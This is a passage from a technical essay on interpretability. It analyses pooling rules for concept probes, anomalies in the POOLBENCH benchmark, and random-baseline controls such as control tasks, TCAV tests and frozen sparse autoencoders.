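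At the same strict threshold, one random token detects the concept in under 2% of the inputs that contain it, because the token must both belong to the concept and pass the threshold. Tuning the random-token rule for F1 would instead make it flag every input, for an F1 of 0.67. The F1 gap between the maximum and the random token is then 0.20 at the strict threshold and 0.03 at the loose one, with the same token scores. A near-tie in F1 can therefore result from a badly chosen threshold as well as from shared noise.

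To bring in the mean, the model needs full scores instead of pass rates. Let all scores have normal noise with standard deviation s, and let k of the n tokens be raised by d. The mean rule's shift is kd/n and its noise is s/√n, so

AUROC(mean) = Φ(kd / (s√(2n)))

Two cases with 100 tokens show how the rules differ:

| Signal | Maximum | Mean | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens raised by 2s | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
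| 1 token raised by 4s | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The maximum does equally well whether ten tokens carry a moderate signal or one token carries a strong one. The mean nearly matches it in the first case but falls far behind in the second. A local signal therefore gives the maximum a large advantage only if it is strong in the few tokens that carry it.

### Which rules should tie, and which should win?

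Together the two models predict the following orders, provided that each rule has a well-tuned threshold.

| Where the signal is | Predicted order |
|---|---|
| In every token, with mostly shared noise | all four rules nearly tie |
| In every token, with mostly separate noise | mean, then maximum, then last and random tied |
| Moderate, in a fair number of tokens | maximum and mean close, both well above random |
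| Strong, in very few tokens | maximum, then mean, then random near chance |
| Nowhere along the concept vector | all four at chance |

How the last token ranks depends on whether its position is special. In a left-to-right language model, it comes after everything else, so it should beat a random token when the concept appears late. However, Klafka and Ettinger found that GPT's vector for the object noun held surprisingly little information about the object itself, even though the noun was the last word of the sentence. In an image, the last token is usually the patch in the bottom right corner, and there is no general reason for it to beat a random one.

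Both models are simplifications, because attention makes many local concepts behave like a mixture of the two. A dog, for example, raises the scores of its own patches a lot and those of the background a little. In the case with ten tokens raised by 2s, raising the other 90 by only 0.3s would lift the random token's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62. A random token can therefore perform well above chance even when the maximum is a much better rule.

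The assumption of independent errors also makes the maximum look worse at the loose threshold than it might be in practice. *ByteMark (2026)*, a paper on watermarks for AI-written text, describes two extremes for any search over several scores. Taking the best score adds no false alarms if all the scores produce them on the same inputs, and adds the most if their errors are independent. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are somewhere in between. Suppose that the 100 tokens form ten blocks of ten, the concept fills one block, and all tokens in a block pass or fail together. The loose threshold then flags 18% of the inputs without the concept instead of 87%. But it also finds only half of those with the concept, because the ten concept tokens no longer give ten separate chances.

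### How input length changes the order

The maximum has more chances to go wrong in a longer input. The strict threshold above lets 0.05% of ordinary tokens pass. If an evaluator keeps it for inputs of other lengths, the false-alarm rate becomes:

| Tokens per input | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, maximum rule | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 99% |

The mean has a different problem with longer texts. If the concept still occupies only ten tokens, each extra token dilutes it. With ten tokens raised by 2s, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the mean's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.67. The maximum's AUROC also falls, because a longer text has more ordinary tokens that could score as high as those ten, but it falls only to about 0.78.

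*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports both failures in a real system, whose probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes and chose their thresholds without long inputs, then tested the probes on attack requests of under 10,000 tokens and on attack requests placed in very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

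| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Maximum over windows of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

MultiMax takes the highest token score along each of several learned directions and adds them up. The mean probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, as expected from dilution, while the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged most harmless long prompts. The other MultiMax probe had far fewer false alarms, so the size of the effect also depends on the probe. The last probe computes a weighted average within each short window and then takes the highest result. Averaging within a window reduces the influence of a single stray token, and taking the highest result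 keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting an attack, which may be why this probe performed best on both problems. The long prompts also contain large amounts of code, so length isn't the only difference between the two test sets.

For the mean, a fixed threshold can go wrong in the opposite direction, when inputs become shorter. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so more of them cross the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan show that a threshold with false-alarm rate α at length n₀ has, at length n, the rate

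1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A rate of 1% becomes 5.0% at half the original length and 12.2% at a quarter. The formula assumes that the average score of harmless inputs stays the same at all lengths, and that correlations between tokens fade with distance. If all tokens share most of their noise, with ρ = 0.9 for every pair, going from 100 tokens to 25 leaves the 1% rate almost unchanged.

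Janga and Zhan's tests on real detectors show how much the first assumption matters. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on human-written passages of 200 tokens and applied them to passages of 10. The false-alarm rate rose to 29.4% for Binoculars, a detector whose average score on human text doesn't depend on length. It fell to 1.0% for a detector based on the text's probability under GPT-2, because that detector's average score drops in short passages. Choosing a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to about 5% for every detector and length. But short passages still contain less evidence, and even with these separate thresholds, Binoculars caught 59% of AI-written passages of 200 tokens and only 11% of those with 10.

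The same remedy can work for the maximum rule, with a similar loss in detection. To keep false alarms at 5% when inputs have 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the threshold must let through only about 0.005% of ordinary tokens. If the noise is normal, the share of concept tokens that pass then drops from 15% to about 5%, and the rule detects 44% of the inputs with the concept instead of 81%.

A random token avoids this problem because its false-alarm rate depends on the share of ordinary tokens that pass the threshold, not their number. A single threshold can therefore handicap the maximum and the mean, but not the random token, on a dataset of mixed lengths.

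## How does a random token fare when a probe is trained for each pooling rule?

The detectors in the SuperActivator study use concept vectors that are fixed in advance, so a pooling rule can score badly only because the vector doesn't suit the tokens that rule uses. Training a new probe for each rule avoids this problem. Agarwal does this for 19 pooling rules in the benchmark POOLBENCH, where the random token ties with the last token and comes within 0.015 AUROC of the best rule. But the benchmark's results contain several anomalies, some large enough to create or hide a gap of that size.

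### The scores

POOLBENCH covers 17 concepts in English text, including academic tone, toxicity and hedging, and three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, but the toxicity and deference texts are much shorter. Nearly every concept has about 700 positive and 700 negative passages. Agarwal divides the passages into five parts, called folds, trains a probe on four folds and scores the fifth. Repeating this for each fold gives every passage a score from a probe that was not trained on it.

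The table gives the AUROC of six rules, averaged over all concepts and models. It also gives each rule's average rank among the 19, where 1 is best.

| Rule | Mean AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four chunk averages (winner) | 0.7799 | 4.70 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7700 | 6.97 |
| Random token | 0.7649 | 7.88 |
| Last token | 0.7640 | 13.12 |
| Maximum in each dimension | 0.7475 | 11.64 |
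| First token | 0.5018 | 13.00 |

The first token is the true chance control. It is the start-of-text marker, and its vector is the same for every passage, so a probe can't learn anything from it. Probes trained on it score between 0.489 and 0.508 on individual concepts in Llama and Gemma. Probes trained on a random token score far higher, so a random token carries information about many of the concepts.

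Agarwal estimates that differences between these averages are reliable above about 0.015. The random token beats the last token by 0.0009, which is far below that threshold, and the winner beats the random token by 0.0150, which is right at it.

The method used to find the concept direction matters much more than the pooling rule. Averaged over all rules, the mean difference scores 0.737 and a method from representation engineering 0.591. That gap is about nine times the one between the winning rule and the last token. (Agarwal describes the probes as logistic regressions, but the average of the main results equals the score listed for the mean difference, not the 0.731 listed for logistic regression. The main results may therefore come from mean-difference directions. Either way, each rule gets a direction of its own.)

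Six of the 17 concepts are so easy that almost every rule scores above 0.95. In several of them, the two classes come from entirely different sources. For example, the examples of bureaucratic prose are mostly summaries and texts of US bills, while the counterexamples are Yelp reviews. Almost any part of a passage is enough to distinguish a bill from a Yelp review, so a perfect score on this concept doesn't prove that the probe has found bureaucratic style itself.

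### What the rank test can tell apart

Agarwal ranks the 19 rules for each combination of concept and model, then uses a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ more than would be expected by chance. They do (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶), but Agarwal notes that many of the significant differences involve a few very weak rules.

A second test, the Nemenyi test, compares the rules in pairs. Two rules differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical distance

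CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where k is the number of rules, N is the number of independent comparisons, and q is a constant from a statistical table, about 3.5 for 19 rules at the 5% level. With an effective N of 12.1, Agarwal gets a critical distance of 8.07. Applying it to the published ranks gives these results, which the paper does not state itself:

| Pair | Difference in average rank | Above 8.07? |
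|---|---|---|
| Winner and last token | 8.42 | yes |
| Random token and last token | 5.24 | no |
| Winner and random token | 3.18 | no |

The winner beats the last token, then, but the test cannot separate the random token from either of them.

Agarwal reports 77 significant pairs, but only 15 pairs of published ranks are more than 8.07 apart. A distance of 4.8, the value for N = 34, gives exactly 77. There are 34 combinations of concept and model left after Agarwal's check that a linear probe is adequate. At 4.8, the random token does beat the last token, but it still ties with the winner.

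The larger distance is probably the safer choice. The three models process the same passages, so their results on one concept are not three independent comparisons.

A more basic problem with the ranks is that the first token, which carries no information, has a slightly better average rank than the last token. This is possible because nearly every other rule scores below 0.5 on five concepts. In Gemma, the first token ranks first of 19 rules on all five concepts.

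### Why would a probe score below chance?

The five concepts are causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation density. Their AUROC is typically around 0.42, and the last token gets only 0.34 on legal formality in Llama. These scores are too low, and too consistent across rules and models, to be noise, because a probe that has learned nothing should score around 0.5, sometimes above and sometimes below. Agarwal nevertheless calls the scores near chance and concludes that the models don't represent the concepts well at the chosen layer.

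A likely cause is the way the benchmark builds its negative examples. For these concepts, each negative is a near-copy of a positive passage, rewritten to remove or replace the telltale words. If the folds are drawn at random without keeping pairs together, about 80% of test passages have their counterpart in the training data. The probe learns the counterpart's label and gives the test passage a similar score, which is wrong because the two have opposite labels.

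A simple model shows when this pushes the AUROC below 0.5. Let t be the content that both passages share, measured from the average passage, and let the concept add a shift d. The positive passage then has the vector t + d and its rewrite has t. Take the mean difference of m training passages per class as the concept direction. If both members of a pair are in the training data, their shared content cancels out. If the positive is in the test fold, its rewrite leaves an uncancelled −t/m in the direction, which lowers the positive's score by about |t|²/m. In the opposite case, the twin raises a negative's score by the same amount. Positives therefore outscore negatives on average only if

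|d|² > 2|t|² / m

With 700 passages per class and five folds, m is 560, so the shift must be at least 6% as long as the shared content vector. Removing a few instances of "perhaps" from a 400-token passage could easily change its average vector by less than that.

Two other results fit this explanation. First, Agarwal trained small neural networks on these concepts, and they scored up to 0.18 lower than the linear probes. A more flexible probe that memorises twins would be wrong more often, whereas one that overfits to unrelated noise would score near 0.5. Second, among the concepts in Llama and Gemma, averages over all tokens score well below 0.5 only where the negatives are rewrites. Frustration also has rewritten negatives but scores about 0.87, perhaps because softening an angry review changes more of the text.

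The explanation is easy to test by keeping each pair in the same fold and checking whether the scores return to 0.5 or rise above it. Until someone does this, the low scores are poor evidence about what the models represent, because the same bias could hide a weak signal.

### Rules that don't match their definitions

The Gemma results show three more anomalies. The "[CLS]" column is for a rule that Agarwal lists separately from the first-token rule, although the two have the same formula.

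| Concept | First token | "[CLS]" | Last | Random | Mean | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.905 | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Toxicity | 0.501 | 0.811 | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| Deference | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.899 | 0.882 |
| Frustration | 0.500 | 0.672 | 0.846 | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
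| Conditionality | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.753 | 0.420 | 0.421 | 0.534 |
| Legal formality | 0.496 | 0.385 | 0.345 | 0.428 | 0.426 | 0.433 |

Two rules that use the start marker should both score 0.50, but the "[CLS]" rule averages 0.66. It may be using the first real word instead. If so, its perfect score on planning means that the opening word alone separates the two classes, since that word's vector cannot contain information about anything that comes later. The two classes of planning passages would then differ in some trivial way, such as their formatting, and the other rules' perfect scores would be little evidence that the probes detect planning.

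The winning rule cuts a passage into four equal chunks, averages each chunk, and averages the four results. If the passage length is a multiple of four, this is the plain mean. Otherwise the last chunk is slightly shorter, so its tokens get slightly more weight. In a 401-token passage, the chunks have 101, 101, 101 and 98 tokens, and each token in the last chunk has a weight of 1/392 instead of 1/401. For passages of 300 to 500 tokens, no weight differs from the plain mean's by more than about 3%.

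Such a small change can hardly raise the AUROC on conditionality from 0.421 to 0.534. The code probably does something other than the published formula, such as giving the end of the passage much more weight. That weighting would also work well for film reviews, which often end with a verdict. Conditionality alone accounts for about 0.006 of the winner's 0.010 lead over the mean across the whole benchmark.

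In Gemma, the random-token rule stays within 0.002 of mean pooling on at least 14 of the 15 concepts with long passages. It falls clearly behind only on toxicity and deference, where the texts are short. One token can nearly match the average of 400 if tokens share most of their noise. Agreement this close is still surprising, especially because the last token, also a single token, often differs from the mean by much more.

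The random rule's results look even more suspicious on the concepts that score below 0.5. Single tokens drawn separately from two near-identical passages would usually be different words, so the twin effect should largely disappear and the score should move toward 0.5. Instead, the random rule scores 0.428 on legal formality, close to the mean's 0.426. The random rule may therefore average a random share of the tokens instead of using one. That would also explain the results on short texts, where such a share contains only a few tokens.

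If this is right, POOLBENCH has no true random-token baseline, and its tied "random" and mean scores both come from averaging. Checking the code would settle this. For now, the benchmark is weak evidence that one arbitrary token works as well as a whole passage. The last-token scores are firmer evidence about single tokens, since they differ from the mean scores as we would expect if the rules were separate. They are at least 0.98 on all six easy concepts in Llama and at least 0.97 in Gemma.

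### How far can the small gaps be trusted?

The anomalies can change which rule performs better. The next table gives two average gaps in Gemma, calculated from Agarwal's per-concept scores and the published averages.

| Concepts included | Winner minus last token | Random minus last token |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | +0.019 | +0.008 |
| Without the five below chance | +0.001 | −0.014 |
| Also without conditionality | +0.021 | +0.015 |

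Almost all of the best pooling rule's lead over the last token comes from concepts on which both score below 0.5. Without those concepts, the two rules tie, and the last token beats the random token. Removing the concept of conditionality as well puts the random token ahead of the last token again, because the last token outscores it by 0.33 on that concept.

The random and last tokens have nearly the same average AUROC but very different average ranks because the last token does slightly worse on many concepts and much better on conditionality. That large margin raises the last token's average AUROC, but its size doesn't affect the average rank, which depends only on the order of the scores.

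Agarwal argues that pooling matters most on six concepts of medium difficulty, and says the winning pooling rule beats the last token on these by 0.042 to 0.113 in every model. The individual scores don't support this. In Llama, the last token scores higher than the winning rule on film-review sentiment (0.934 to 0.898) and conditionality (0.693 to 0.492). On frustration, the winning rule leads by only 0.007. Toxicity fits the claim, with leads of 0.075 in Llama and 0.067 in Gemma.

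A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in the overall results is therefore not a good reason to prefer one pooling rule to another. The conclusion that the other rules outperform the first token is much safer, because no plausible correction would bring their near-perfect scores on the easy concepts down to 0.5. But even on those concepts, a high score may reflect the source or format of the passages.

### Where the position does matter

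Even when a probe is trained for each pooling rule, some positions are more useful than others. On conditionality in Gemma, the last token scores 0.753 and the average of the last four tokens scores 0.811. The score then falls to 0.784 with eight tokens, 0.714 with 16 and 0.421 with the whole passage. It also falls from four tokens to the whole passage in Llama and Mistral. Whatever the probe detects is concentrated near the end, and averaging over more tokens dilutes it. The probe may be detecting a side effect of the rewriting, which turns conditional clauses into plain statements and could change how passages end.

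Token position can matter more when the same direction is read at different positions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment to last-token vectors in three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. In all three models, the directions for both concepts separated the labels better at the last token than when the detector took the maximum score over all tokens.

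One reason is that such a direction is fitted only on last-token vectors, and vectors at other positions may have a different mean and spread. An early token in an answer also comes before the words that make the answer true or false. Max pooling then takes the highest of many scores from positions the direction was never fitted on.

However, this comparison changes both where the direction is read and how the scores are combined. Taking the maximum score tends to produce false alarms even when the direction is well fitted. Reading the same direction at a single random token would isolate the effect of position.

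The best pooling rule can also vary between tasks when each rule has its own probe. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares the last token, the mean and the maximum on sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance). The probes combine the scores of nearly all layers, so the results don't depend on choosing a layer that happens to suit one rule.

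| Topic | Pooling rule of the best probe | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Last token | Qwen-3-8B | 0.951 |
| Social | Maximum | Qwen-3-8B | 0.922 |
| Governance | Maximum | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 |

These are the best results from four models and three pooling rules, and the probes' scores have 95% intervals of about ±0.010 to ±0.016, so some of the changes in order may be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that no method is best everywhere than that the maximum should be used on governance texts.

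The last token in this study also differs from the last token in POOLBENCH. The researchers place each sentence inside a prompt that directs the model toward the topic, so the final position comes after both the sentence and the prompt. In POOLBENCH, the last token is the end of a passage of 300 to 500 tokens and may be an ordinary word or a comma. Because a prompt can make the final position a natural place for the model to gather information about the concept, a last-token result in one setup may not carry over to the other.

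Researchers should therefore fit a direction at the same kind of position where they will read it. The direction should come from last tokens in inputs with the same format if the detector will read the last token, and from averages if it will read an average. POOLBENCH does this for every rule, which may be one reason so many of its rules score within 0.02 of each other.

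## What do other random controls in interpretability show?

A random-token baseline randomises only which token positions a detector reads. Other controls in interpretability randomise the labels a probe learns, the examples behind a concept vector, the features in a learned dictionary, or the model itself. Each control leaves some parts intact, and its score largely reflects what those parts can do on their own, so a tie between a method and its control means something different in each case.

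### Random labels

A powerful enough probe can memorise a task, and its accuracy is then weak evidence of how the model represents anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving probes a second, meaningless task.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and use it wherever the word occurs. If "dog" draws the tag for prepositions, it counts as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar and context don't help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises well also scores well on new text. (In a permutation test, by contrast, memorising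 the shuffled labels doesn't help with new inputs.)

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results in percent for ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
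| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by grammar. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation. The linear probe finds the same tags in the same vectors with much higher selectivity, so low selectivity in one probe doesn't mean that ELMo lacks the information.

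The difference also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang tried a second task, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A small neural network scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The control may have been easier because each word followed one of only three rules (attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word). Selectivity scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

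Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare representations. The next table shows results for the linear probe. The random-tag accuracies for the untrained network and layer 2 were calculated from the other two columns. The untrained network has random weights but takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
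| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's layer 2 are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude from layer 2's higher selectivity that its probes rely less on word identity, and so must use something ELMo learned about context. That is plausible, but selectivity rises from layer 1 to layer 2 only because accuracy on the random tags falls, while accuracy on the real tags also falls slightly.

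*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other results in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels, which would make the probe alone responsible for learning them. The representation clearly does help in Hewitt and Liang's data, where the same linear probe learns random tags with 76% accuracy on one representation and 65% on another.

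Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original word-level design to part-of-speech probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a check on probes and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a confound in the labels can also produce high selectivity. Agarwal's probe for bureaucratic prose could have high selectivity just by distinguishing US bills from Yelp reviews, because random labels remove every difference between the two sources.

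Passages rarely repeat the way words do, so a control for passage-level probes needs some other property that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes take one hidden state from a model's written reasoning and predict whether copying it into another run (patching) will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is.

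The paper uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate, so a probe can still learn which positions tend to succeed, but not which states at a given position do. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity measured in AUROC is positive for all 50 probes, averaging 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes must therefore pick up more than position. Shuffling labels among passages of similar length would similarly test how much of a concept detector's score comes from length.

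### Random example sets

A linear classifier will find a direction that separates almost any two sets of images, even if neither set has a theme. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* includes a significance test to guard against such meaningless concept vectors.

The test applies to the paper's main measure, the TCAV score, which describes how a concept influences a model's output. For "stripes" and "zebra", it is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the stripes vector raises the model's zebra output. A score of 0.5 means that the step raises the output as often as it lowers it. The analyst refits the vector typically 500 times, each time with the same striped images but a new batch of random ones, and calculates a score for each vector. A two-sided t-test then shows whether the mean score m differs from 0.5:

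t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √500)

where s is the standard deviation of the 500 scores. A Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses halves the significance threshold, for example from 0.05 to 0.025.

This test rejects vectors whose influence changes with the choice of random images. However, all 500 vectors share the same concept images, so they are not 500 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the "concept" is itself a random set of images. For simplicity, let each vector be the average of this set minus the average of a new random batch of the same size, and suppose that a step along any vector moves the zebra output in the same direction for every zebra image. Each score is then 1 if the fixed set lies further than the batch along the direction that raises the zebra output, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the share of batches for which the fixed set lies further along that direction.

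Since the fixed set is another random set, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, a mean is significant if it is more than about 0.05 away from 0.5, so about 90% of meaningless sets would pass the test. The rate should be lower in practice because a step can affect different zebra images differently, but too many meaningless sets still pass because the runs share the same concept images.

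A stricter control fits vectors to many random sets and checks whether the real concept's score falls outside the range of the random vectors' scores. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based explanations, describes a version closer to this, which averages the size of the effect instead of counting how often it is positive, and compares the results for concept images and random images. In this design, the number of separate random sets matters more than the number of refits.

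If a concept scores about the same as random sets of images, then images with no common theme appear just as important to the model's output. The model may still represent the concept without using it for that output. The matching control for a detector would keep the model and the aggregation rule, replace the concept vector with one fitted to random sets, and score that vector on the real labels. A score above chance would show that even an arbitrary direction partly separates examples with the concept from those without it.

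### Random features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for useful directions without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

plus a constant. Each entry in the list is a latent with its own direction dⱼ. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, and judge SAEs by several standard metrics.

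Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these metrics require learned features at all. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions dⱼ stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder's directions stay random, which largely fixes the inputs that each latent responds to. The activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
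- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions dⱼ start at random and can turn during training, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or higher. The encoder learns freely.

In the main results, the frozen versions score close to full training: 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. To measure interpretability, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single most relevant latent classifies a concept. Guessing would score 0.50 on either of these two measures. Causal editing swaps latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts unchanged.

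But no single frozen version achieves all these scores. The table gives averages over three training runs of one SAE design, BatchTopK. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
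| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 on sparse probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which falls far behind on causal editing. The 0.73 on causal editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is well behind on sparse probing.

Each version also still trains the parts that some metrics depend on most. Sparse probing and interpretability depend on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, so its score of 0.69 isn't evidence that random latents detect concepts. Its directions aren't entirely arbitrary either, because Korznikov and colleagues draw them to match the covariance of real activations. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter control for these metrics. It keeps about 62% of full training's lead over guessing on sparse probing, and roughly 30% of its latents score above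 0.7 on interpretability. Those results are substantial for random directions but well below those of full training.

### How far can a soft-frozen direction drift?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point consists of 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new, perpendicular one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The new direction can be any perpendicular one that training finds useful, so the vector can end up with a similarity of 0.6 to a useful feature that was perpendicular to its start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02.

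Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting vector having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the SAE almost certainly can't reproduce the feature's direction exactly. However, a vector with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature can still be very useful.

Their results with tighter limits suggest that the drift matters. The first row below is the Frozen Decoder with directions drawn uniformly, as in the Soft-Frozen versions.

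| Minimum similarity to start | Maximum new component | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (full training) | 1 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

On causal editing, letting the frozen directions rotate even slightly closes most of the gap with fully trained ones. The two SAEs that tied at 0.73 and 0.72 had therefore both learned useful directions. Sparse probing shows no such recovery, which makes sense if sparse probing depends mainly on the encoder.

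Korznikov and colleagues interpret the stable scores under tighter limits as evidence that the metrics are insensitive to learned directions. But the causal editing score drops sharply when the directions are fully frozen, which suggests that this metric is sensitive to them.

### Are the frozen and trained scores really tied?

Many of the gaps are small but statistically significant. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, full training significantly outperforms a frozen version in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison has only three training runs per side, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that the two versions perform equally well.

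In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one trained SAE five times with different random seeds, on the same model and layer as Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment. Chanin used the spread of scores to estimate how far apart two single evaluations must be to show a reliable difference. The threshold is 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.016 for interpretability. The 0.03 gap in sparse probing is therefore within the noise of a single evaluation, while the 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real. These thresholds don't account for differences between training runs, which can be larger.

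The causal editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how well the other facts survive. An edit that does nothing would fail on the first and do perfectly on the second, for a score of about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explains none of the variance in the activations and gets exactly 0.500 on sparse probing, so it has evidently learned nothing, yet it scores 0.485 on causal editing. A fully trained SAE of the same design scores 0.527. Because even a useless SAE can score this close to a trained one, a near-tie between trained and frozen versions is weak evidence about either.

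Chanin's audit also suggests that sparse probing shouldn't be dismissed, even though random features can score well on it. On artificial data with known features, sparse probing scores rise with the true quality of an SAE, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for single features and one latent. Two other common metrics do worse. At some settings, their scores fall as training proceeds, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

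Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design, using several random seeds, and judging the gap on each metric separately. Their data support this advice better than they support the claim that frozen and trained SAEs perform equally well.

### What the synthetic test adds

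Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

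In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

An SAE that recovers only 8% of the features can still capture much of what happens in a typical input, because the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature activity under this frequency distribution. It would be a poor tool for finding rare concepts, though. The setting with equal frequencies shows more clearly that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. TopK's success in that setting doesn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again perform almost as well as fully trained ones.

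### Why random directions can detect concepts

The Frozen Encoder also uses random directions, with each latent responding to one in the model's activation space. Its best single latent classifies concepts with 63.8% accuracy on average, compared with 72.1% after full training and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents will line up with a concept by chance.

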